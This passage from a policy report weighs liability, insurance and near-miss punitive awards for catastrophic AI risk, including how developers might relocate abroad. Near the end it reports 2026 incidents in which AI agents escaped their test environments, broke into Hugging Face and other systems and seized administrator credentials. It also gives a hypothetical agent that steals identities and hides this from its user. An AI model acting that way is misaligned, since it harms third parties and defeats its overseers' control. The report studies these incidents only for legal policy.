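Together these provide about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above that, and the law does not specify a source of funding. Reactor owners would pay their shares in yearly installments, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. In 2024 Congress extended the system for new reactors until the end of 2065.

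No American accident has used up the first layer. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island led to payments of about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, however, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Compensation for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. The international Paris Convention provides much less. It requires at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other member states, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

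#### The size of the subsidy

The liability cap is a subsidy because reactor owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* valued it at about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The estimate assumes an accident doing $500 billion of damage happens three times in 100 million years. Such accidents would cost an average of only $15,000 a year, so the $600,000 must either include more frequent accidents or contain a mistake.

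Academic estimates have been much higher. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in Regulation (2002), describes one of up to $33 million a year per reactor. He and a coauthor later corrected an error in it, which reduced it about tenfold. He considers both figures unreliable because they assume that insurers base their premiums on the true risk of a large accident, which he thinks nobody knows.

The highest of these estimates is more than 50 times the lowest, even though nuclear engineers had been studying reactor accidents for decades. A jury estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe would have far less evidence to use.

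Heyes thinks the liability cap weakens reactor owners' incentive to prevent the worst accidents, but found almost no evidence on how much. Owners have other reasons to be careful, since an accident would destroy an expensive reactor and regulators can punish carelessness.

#### Capped liability for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) treats the nuclear liability system as a model for AI. Under this proposal, developers of the most advanced models would face strict liability for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. For losses above the cap, Trout favors the government scheme in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, whereas Weil wants developers to pay through damages awarded in near-miss cases.

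Trout argues that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. This depends on whether more safety spending would still reduce the risk. Suppose the developer with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe is fully insured up to a $200 billion cap, and its insurer can see how careful it is. Its premium then reflects a fifth of the expected harm, so k is 0.2. In the earlier model, it spends $139 million on safety and leaves $500 million of expected harm. Raising the cap to $1 trillion would make it spend another $161 million, which would prevent $400 million of expected harm.

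If the first $139 million had already paid for every useful precaution, Trout would be right that a higher cap affects only activity. Less activity could still be an improvement, because a cap also lets developers release systems that are worth less than the harm they risk. Trout responds that AI has large external benefits, which justify keeping premiums affordable. Weil would rather pay for those benefits directly.

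Trout's stronger argument is that insurers can help prevent accidents. American nuclear insurers inspect plants and share their recommendations with the owners. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. Each owner may have to pay for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to want the others inspected. A similar pool of AI developers could discover dangerous practices before a near-miss.

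### Negligence and strict liability near insolvency

In Ramakrishnan's example of a 1% risk of either $1 trillion or $5 trillion in damage, only negligence liability gives the developer a reason to choose the safer release, and that reason can be strong. If the developer has almost $1 trillion, a 1% chance of losing it all is an expected loss of almost $10 billion, so a precaution that gives it a one-in-five chance of escaping liability is worth almost $2 billion.

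The advantage is smaller for a poorer developer. Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system has a 2% chance of doing $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns show each program's total cost to the developer under strict liability, including safety spending and expected damages. The final column assumes that a near-miss is certain and that the award equals the catastrophic harm the developer should have expected.

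| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total cost if it pays only after a catastrophe | Developer's total cost with a near-miss award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

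The comprehensive program is best for society, but a developer that pays only after a catastrophe chooses the basic one. A negligence rule could improve on this if the advanced program were enough to satisfy a court. The developer would then choose that program, because spending $50 million to escape liability is cheaper than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to pay. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive program as well, but in this example the incentive is too weak. Even with no precautions, the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive program to avoid liability.

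A near-miss award changes the result because the developer must pay while it is still solvent, and the amount rises with the danger. The developer then chooses the comprehensive program even under strict liability. In the trillion-dollar example, if a near-miss were certain to happen, the award would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the more dangerous one. A developer with several hundred billion dollars could pay either award, so it would no longer be indifferent between the two releases.

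Ramakrishnan's argument matters again when near-misses are rare, because the developer may be unable to pay the larger award that the multiplier rule then requires. In the $5 billion example, if the chance of a near-miss is below about one in twelve, the developer's cheapest choice under strict liability is to spend nothing and risk bankruptcy. If the chance is one in twenty, spending nothing costs the developer $250 million on average. The comprehensive program costs $400 million under strict liability, but only $200 million if negligence law excuses developers that adopt it. In this case, only negligence leads to the right level of care.

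Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers more influence. They can tell executives that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin, which is not true under strict liability if any large disaster would bankrupt the company anyway. With near-miss awards, they could make a similar argument under either rule, because a company with a safer system would face a smaller award.

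### Which AI developers could pay

The largest developers could pay a near-miss award as large as the one in Weil's clinical trial example. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. An award of $2 billion is about 0.1% of that. Even if courts multiplied the award by ten because near-misses are rare, it would be just over 1%.

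An award of $200 billion, the expected harm from the earlier system with a 20% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, would be much harder to pay. It is about 11% of Anthropic's first-day market value and more than twice the roughly $81 billion of shares sold in the offering. Because a company cannot spend its market value, the developer would have to borrow or sell new shares to pay the award. It would have to do so just after a court had found its system extremely dangerous, when investors would probably value the company much less.

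No developer could pay for the catastrophe itself. A million deaths would cost $10 trillion, almost six times Anthropic's first-day value. Weil's proposal is designed for this situation, where large developers can mostly pay for near-misses but not for catastrophes.

A start-up with $50 million could pay only 2.5% of a $2 billion award. In the safety-spending model, its k would be 0.025 before it took any precautions, and it would spend nothing on safety. Raising the award to $20 billion wouldn't change that, but a large developer would have to pay far more. High awards could therefore overdeter the companies that can pay them without making the others more careful.

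Punitive damages could also move risky work to companies that cannot pay them. In Boomhower's theory, bankruptcy protection lowers the liability costs of judgment-proof firms, which then take on projects that a safer company would have run and some that nobody should run. Suppose an AI system would earn $500 million but is certain to cause a near-miss that leads to a $2 billion award. A large developer that can't make the system safer would abandon it, but a start-up with $50 million could release it, lose that money and still come out ahead if its owners had already taken out the profits. The Texas rule reversed this kind of shift by making small operators show that they could pay.

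Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run or modify a copy. Some belong to very large companies and could pay an award, but others are small and earn little from the models they give away. After a near-miss, an open-weight developer cannot recall the copies, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it. An award may persuade the open-weight developer to be more careful next time, but the model it has already released is still dangerous.

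It may also be unclear who should pay. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts any court would hold the original developer liable for a wrong diagnosis if the developer had no reason to distrust the university. Courts have been reluctant to impose strict liability on makers of sound components that other companies put into defective products, partly because the makers could hardly insure against every possible use. If courts treat AI models the same way, the only liable party after a near-miss may be a small company that modified someone else's model.

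### Insuring AI

Requiring insurance is the obvious way to cover harm that developers cannot pay for, and both Trout and Weil support it, but it is difficult to find anyone to sell it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. For example, all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, and owners rely on the separate Price-Anderson system instead.

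Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that lawmakers would have to create the market. Ideally, a single specialized insurer would cover a few large developers for catastrophic risks only, and those developers would preferably own it together. The law would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement with an insurer it owns alone, because the developer's money would still be the only money at risk.

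Such an insurer could also correct for developers' optimism. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risks, because they are the most willing to take them. A premium makes even an optimistic developer pay up front for a remote possibility of ruin. But Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged clients to hide information that could hurt them in court. Underpriced insurance could leave a developer less careful than it would be with no insurance.

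The Texas insurers had an easier job than AI insurers would, because they could look at an operator's past violations and estimate the cost of plugging a well, which averaged about $14,000. AI insurers would have no comparable record of catastrophes, so Trout expects them to study how a disaster might happen, as nuclear insurers do. AI insurers would also have to define what they were insuring, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A near-miss would be especially hard to define because it depends on something that did not happen.

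Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also leave the people it is supposed to protect worse off, unless the gains in safety are worth more than the extra insurance costs. Many victims already have health insurance that covers their injuries. If developers are strictly liable, their insurers pay for some of the same injuries again, and customers bear the cost through higher prices.

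This is a serious objection to strict liability for everyday accidents, but it applies much less to near-miss awards. In Weil's clinical trial example, the victims' own insurance could duplicate at most the $10 million of compensation. The other $2 billion pays for a risk to the public that no health insurer covers.

Some American states also make punitive damages harder to insure by barring insurers from paying them. Developers in those states could post collateral instead, but if setting money aside costs a company 10% a year, $2 billion of collateral costs it $200 million a year, even if its system is perfectly safe. A one-in-ten chance of a $2 billion award also has an expected cost of $200 million, so a developer facing that chance would bear twice the intended charge in the first year. A small company might be unable to raise the collateral at all. In Texas, a larger operator could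 take over a good well from a company that couldn't get a bond, but a useful AI system might have no other developer ready to release it.

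## Evidence on whether strict liability drives AI development abroad

A developer can also put its money out of a court's reach by moving to another country. Opponents of strict liability warn that it would drive AI companies to less safety-conscious countries. Leakage is the share of discouraged activity that moves to another jurisdiction instead of stopping. If leakage is high enough, strict liability could increase the risk of catastrophe.

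### When leakage cancels the benefit

Suppose liability removes some AI activity that carries a risk of d per unit. A share L of it moves to a place where the risk is f per unit. For each unit removed, the world is spared d of risk but takes on L × f, so total risk falls only if

L < d/f

If AI development is no more dangerous abroad than at home, total risk falls unless all of the development that strict liability stops at home moves abroad. If it is three times as dangerous abroad, total risk falls only if less than a third moves. If half moves, removing 100 units of risk at home adds 150 abroad.

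This condition applies best to catastrophes that could hurt people anywhere. A faulty medical chatbot mostly harms the people who use it, so moving it abroad makes the first country safer, even if the world as a whole is no safer.

The condition also leaves out the companies that stay, which now have a reason to be more careful. In the earlier safety-spending model, a developer with no liability leaves $2 billion of expected harm, while one liable for all the harm it causes leaves $100 million. With ten such developers, the total is $20 billion without liability. If each would leave $6 billion after moving abroad, the total falls to $18.7 billion when liability drives three of them away, but rises to $24.6 billion when it drives away four.

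Leakage also lowers the best award for release decisions. An award of A stops projects worth less than A to their developers and drives away developers that can move for less than A. Raising the award slightly costs society about A for each additional project affected, because the developer either gives up a project worth about A or pays about A to move it. The best award equals the average expected harm avoided per affected project, which is d − L × f, or the expected harm at home minus the leakage rate times the expected harm abroad. For a system with $2 billion of expected harm, 25% leakage and equal danger abroad, the best award is $1.5 billion, or a k of 0.75. The best award for safety spending is still $2 billion, because a developer that stays and takes more care doesn't move any risk abroad.

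### What a developer escapes by moving

Courts often apply the law of the place of injury, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* explains, so a company that trains its models in Singapore and sells them in the United States can still face an American lawsuit. The law in such cases is largely untested. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked the mayor to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead.

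In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that strong liability in one country may push AI development into others, and that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer with few assets in the victims' country. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. A treaty between the United States and China would help most, but he concedes that it may not be feasible.

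The table shows what a developer gains from different kinds of move out of a country with strict liability.

| What the developer does | Can victims in that country sue? | Can they collect? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains abroad but keeps its offices, assets and customers | Yes | Yes |
| Moves its offices and assets but keeps its customers | Yes | Mainly from whatever it still owns or earns there |
| Stops selling there | Only if its system hurts them anyway | Probably not |
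| Publishes model weights from abroad | Unclear | Probably not |

Liability is least settled when a developer publishes a model's weights. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a hypothetical Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives false advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. A Chinese developer's liability would be similarly unclear if an American hospital built on its model.

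Near-miss awards can also fall short when a risk crosses borders, because some of the people harmed may live in countries that don't grant such awards. Suppose 40 of the 100 volunteers in Weil's clinical trial live in the United States and the other 60 live in countries that have not adopted his scheme. The formula gives each American $20 million in punitive damages, or $800 million in total, so k is only about 0.4. An American court could fix this by counting only the $4 million of harm to Americans as compensable harm, which would raise each award to $50 million and the total to $2 billion. But if a second country adopted the scheme and did the same, the developer would pay twice for one risk. Countries would need to agree on how to divide the charge as well as how to collect it.

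### Evidence from pollution rules

In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that strict environmental rules generally have small effects on companies' competitiveness and can encourage companies to invent cleaner technology. Abiri (2025) cites the review in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

Steelmaking is only loosely comparable to AI development. A steelworks is much harder to move than a software company, which suggests that AI developers would be more likely than steelmakers to move abroad to escape strict rules. But a steelmaker that moves can avoid its old country's pollution rules and still sell steel there. An AI developer that moves is still liable for injuries in the countries where it sells its product, so it gains less by moving.

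### SB 1047 and the warnings about California

The best-known warnings that AI companies would leave were about SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It did not impose strict liability. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and expensive modifications of those models.

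California's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The penalty covered violations that injured someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, so the bill would have allowed small fines for some near-misses. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million, compared with the $2 billion charge in Weil's clinical trial. The attorney general could also have sought damages, but punitive damages would still have required malice, oppression or fraud under California's existing rule.

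The bill would also have let courts make a developer and its affiliates all pay if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and this would have kept the state from collecting. That would have helped when a subsidiary had no money, but less when its parent had no assets in the United States.

In a letter opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. OpenAI added that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state, but did not say that it would leave. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capital firm a16z predicted the bill would chill AI investment and expansion. According to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation*, unnamed sources said that OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because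 of the uncertainty. If so, OpenAI did respond to the bill, but by pausing an expansion rather than moving.

According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener replied that leaving would make no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. His reply addresses the warning about incorporating elsewhere but not the one about withholding models, though a company that withheld its models would lose its Californian customers.

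Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their uses were. He worried that it could curtail innovation but did not mention companies leaving. He noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and credited this to the state's research institutions, workforce and intellectual freedom.

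The veto left the warnings untested, and later laws test them only weakly. California's SB 53 of 2025 dropped liability provisions after industry lobbying, according to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that by October 2026 New York and Illinois also had laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models.

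No leading developer appears to have left California because of these laws. OpenAI even asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month it was negotiating over a California chatbot law. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) presents this as a change in the company's approach to state rules. A company's warnings about a bill are evidently a poor guide to what it will do once the bill is law. But reporting rules cost far less than a $2 billion award, so the companies' acceptance of them is weak evidence of how they would react to such an award.

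### Products withheld from Europe

The European Union has been the other main target of such threats. According to a Reuters report that Abiri cites, OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if its planned AI rules were too strict. The company did not leave. The rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports.

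In June 2026 Apple also said that it would not offer its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and it gave no launch date. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports that Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act. The Act is a competition law, so the dispute was not about liability for injuries. Chen (2026), in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, reports that users in China also have to wait. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) reports a finding that data protection rules have slowed the arrival of large language models.

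*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists liability among the reasons organizations abandon AI systems or never build them. It also describes "regulatory flight", in which organizations choose not to develop a technology in regions with stricter rules. Abandoning a project and moving it elsewhere can look alike from outside, but only abandoning it removes the risk.

When a developer withholds a finished product from Europe, Europeans lose its benefits while the developer continues to train and run the system elsewhere. They would still be in danger if the system could escape human control. A country that is a small part of a developer's market may therefore get little protection if it alone imposes large awards. The United States is in a stronger position because leading developers have their offices, assets and many of their customers there.

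### Training that did move

Some Chinese frontier AI development has moved abroad because US export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centers across Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Offshore training had increased steadily since April of that year, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

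The companies usually leased data centers from non-Chinese owners, which American rules allowed. For example, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, remotely used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese companies can also install their own server cabinets in the region and bring the trained models home.

Training can evidently move abroad quickly without the company or most of its staff, but it does not always do so. DeepSeek trained its models in China, where it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export controls began. Chinese companies also cannot send private data out of the country, so they have to customize models for many local clients in China.

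Export controls restrict where chips can go, so a Chinese company can get around them by using chips in another country. A developer would gain much less by moving its training to avoid strict liability, because liability depends on where people are hurt. An American developer that trained in Malaysia would owe the same damages to American victims. A tax or licensing rule that applied only to training runs on American soil would be much easier to avoid, so strict liability should drive less training abroad than some of the alternatives.

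### Competitors that are already abroad

Liability could also shift the lead in AI to another country without any company moving. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. If an American developer delays or drops a system, some of its customers may switch to a Chinese one. Something similar happened after the jaw implant lawsuits, when American companies' implant patents fell more than foreign companies' did.

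The same condition applies, with L as the share of the lost use that goes to the rival and f as the danger of the rival's system. Suppose the American system has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the Chinese system's chance is 0.1% because it is less capable, total risk falls even if every customer switches. If its chance is 0.6% because its developer takes less care, total risk rises if more than a third of customers switch.

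A less capable rival may be safer, but only until it catches up. Abiri cites figures showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 to China's $9.3 billion.

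Abiri concludes that no country should give up safety rules for a lead that disappears so quickly. The same figures also mean that a short delay could lose the lead. Society loses little from that if the lead is worth only a few months of extra sales, but if the first developer of AGI would gain lasting dominance, a few months could decide who gets it. In Tan's race model, making only one player liable determines the winner and doesn't change the risk of catastrophe.

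Abiri describes how published research, open models and researchers who change jobs carry ideas from one country to another. If Chinese developers rely on American discoveries, slower progress in the United States would slow them too, and leakage would be smaller. But Weil points out that a developer that publishes what it knows can help rivals catch up, which puts pressure on the leaders to hurry. He thinks no court could hold the developer liable for the resulting harm.

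China's 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments and algorithm filings, but the government dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's view that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. The measures also require AI services to respect "core socialist values", so passing a security assessment does not mean a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

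American courts could still reach American companies that use Chinese models. If those companies faced the same near-miss awards as developers, they could not avoid them by switching to a Chinese model. The threat of an award would deter a large bank or hospital chain, but a start-up without the assets to pay one might take the risk.

### What holds developers in place

American AI developers have strong reasons to stay in the United States. They have access to large amounts of investment there. Their staff also want to work near other leading researchers, so the first company to leave might lose many of its researchers.

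Some of these ties are weaker than they look. Export controls make China a poor destination for an American developer that needs the best chips, but those chips are available in Singapore and Malaysia. Researchers can move too. Abiri cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, which means many of those now working elsewhere have already moved once.

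The size of the award matters more than whether liability is strict. Even if Anthropic expected to pay a $2 billion award every year forever, the present value of those payments at a 10% discount rate would be $20 billion, or just over 1% of its first-day market value. Giving up its American customers would almost certainly cost more. An expected charge of $200 billion for each dangerous release would be a much stronger reason to leave, or to build dangerous systems in a subsidiary that had never had American assets.

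The risk of driving AI development abroad therefore comes mostly from very high awards. Start-ups could move more easily than large developers, but many lack the assets to pay large damages, so they have less to gain by leaving. The companies that would pay the damages would also lose the most by moving.

Governments could also give developers a legal reason to stay. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers who meet the safety standards of a government-authorized private body should be protected from tort lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer that left would no longer need this protection for customers abroad, but any company that wanted to sell in the United States would still benefit from it. The protection would weaken deterrence wherever the private body's standards are too low. If it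 covered only misuse, though, victims could still sue over a system that deceived people on its own, as in Weil's clinical trial.

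## AI laws, bills and incidents: which error is being made now

Warnings that liability will drive developers abroad are about awards of many billions of dollars. Under the laws that apply in December 2026, AI developers pay far less than that for catastrophic risk. Most of these laws require no payment until someone gets hurt or a company breaks a rule.

### What existing law charges

California's SB 53 of 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, and to report certain incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Ramakrishnan notes that both laws cover models that act on their own as well as models that people misuse. California's definition, for example, includes a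 cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The developer in Weil's clinical trial example risked $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm. Under SB 53, it would owe nothing if it had published a plan and followed it, and at most $1 million if it had broken the law once. That maximum is 0.0005 times the expected harm, so k would be at most 0.0005.

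The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A separate directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, makes software companies strictly liable for defective products, but only individuals can claim, and only for harm that has happened. Neither directive would make a developer pay damages for risking a catastrophe that did not happen.

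The EU's AI Act comes closer, allowing the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, three-quarters of the charge in Weil's example. But this limit depends on the company's sales, not on how dangerous its systems are.

#### Lawsuits over chatbot deaths

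The first large group of tort suits over general-purpose AI models mostly concerns suicides. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled in 2025 that a chatbot is a product, which allows product liability claims. In another, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged his suicide and that the company had cut months of planned safety testing to one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable precautions.

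Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Every developer claimed to have been careful. Courts have therefore not yet had to settle the disagreement between Ramakrishnan and Weil over whether a developer can be liable for negligence if it took every known precaution.

These suits could lead to large awards, including punitive damages, but they concern harm that has already happened. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is dangerous, but that danger is probably weak evidence about the chance of a global disaster. Courts might therefore charge developers the right amount, or even too much, for everyday harm while charging almost nothing for catastrophic risk.

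### Bills that would raise or lower liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 for American states to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Harm counts as catastrophic if it meets any of these conditions:

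- It kills at least 100 people.
- It seriously injures or sickens at least 500 people.
- It significantly disrupts critical infrastructure.
- It does more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill has no provision for punitive damages or near-misses. It would leave existing claims in place, so a victim could still seek punitive damages under a state's ordinary rules. A state attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure.

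Strict liability would therefore begin at about the point where developers start to have trouble paying. An accident that killed nobody but narrowly missed killing millions would bring no liability under the bill. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release. This is true for disasters they could survive financially, but much less so for larger ones.

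The bill could also make developers pay too much for useful products, because it adds up deaths over any 12-month period. Suppose a medical chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gives bad advice that kills 100 people a year and good advice that saves 1,000. The 100 deaths would count as a catastrophe even if they happened one at a time. At $10 million per life, the developer would owe $1 billion a year for a product that saves a net 900 lives a year.

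#### The case for blocking state laws

Other proposals would reduce liability. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot by itself override a state's tort law.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law supported the moratorium. In Weil's account, Frazier argues that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. Frazier also thinks that norms around AI are too new for courts to rely on and that judges and state officials lack the expertise to apply liability consistently.

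Weil replies that tort law rests on much the same principles in every state. Strict liability makes differences between states even less important, because developers don't have to check which precautions each state requires. Weil thinks officials' limited expertise favors liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the companies that know most about their systems. He would accept a federal liability law, but expects a moratorium to leave nothing in place of state law, because Congress has passed so little technology legislation.

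This is a good answer for compensatory damages, because each victim recovers only once. But after a near miss, courts in several states, like courts in several countries, could each award damages for the whole risk of catastrophe. That is a stronger argument for federal law than any Weil attributes to Frazier.

Weil also helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that deals with harm for which nobody may be liable today. In his example, a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides this from the user. To make the developer pay under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that it should have taken. Under the bill, they would need to show only that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen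 it.

A moratorium would barely change what developers pay for catastrophic risk, because they pay so little now. Its main effect on that risk would be to stop states from adopting a scheme like Weil's.

### The AI agents that escaped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

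OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Other affected organizations include the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has warned dozens more that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.

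The company's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, calls the Hugging Face attack the most severe activity of this kind the company has found. It attributes the attack to models that used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

This attack fits Weil's idea of a near-miss better than the chatbot deaths do. The agents acted against their developer's wishes and did limited damage, and the company did not notice in time. Better containment and monitoring would have made both the attack and a more serious escape less likely. But the agents were apparently trying to complete a test rather than gain lasting power, so the attack may have been far from a catastrophe.

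#### Could the victims sue?

Weil's scheme requires a victim with a compensable injury, and the law may not recognize one here. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's online database without damaging it. The company spends heavily to investigate the threat and protect itself, but tort law offers no remedy for this. Product liability does not cover internal tests either, because the developer has not sold or distributed anything.

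Ramakrishnan thinks courts should borrow from computer crime law to create a duty to prevent such intrusions. He also suggests letting a victim take a case to a jury without further proof of negligence if the model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. Both changes would make near-miss awards easier to get without imposing strict liability.

California's computer crime statute already lets the owner of a breached system recover the cost of checking it, and allows punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud. Since January 2026, the state has also barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

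The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relied on both laws when it sued OpenAI in September. It asked for an injunction to prevent further intrusions (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state wants an injunction, the return of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. But the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing.

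#### How large should the award be?

If the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack had between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the award should be between $1 million and $1 billion. The table compares these amounts with what OpenAI or a similar company might pay under current law, assuming it pays the full amount.

| Possible charge | Amount | k if the right award is $1 million | k if the right award is $1 billion |
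|---|---|---|---|
| California's suit, with 80 violations | $200,000 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| One maximum penalty under SB 53 | $1 million | 1 | 0.001 |
| Largest AI Act fine for a company with $50 billion in sales | $1.5 billion | 1,500 | 1.5 |
| California's suit, with a million violations | $2.5 billion | 2,500 | 2.5 |

The first and last rows differ only in whether the court counts each loss of control or each user whom OpenAI misled as one violation. Neither count is related to the chance of a catastrophe.

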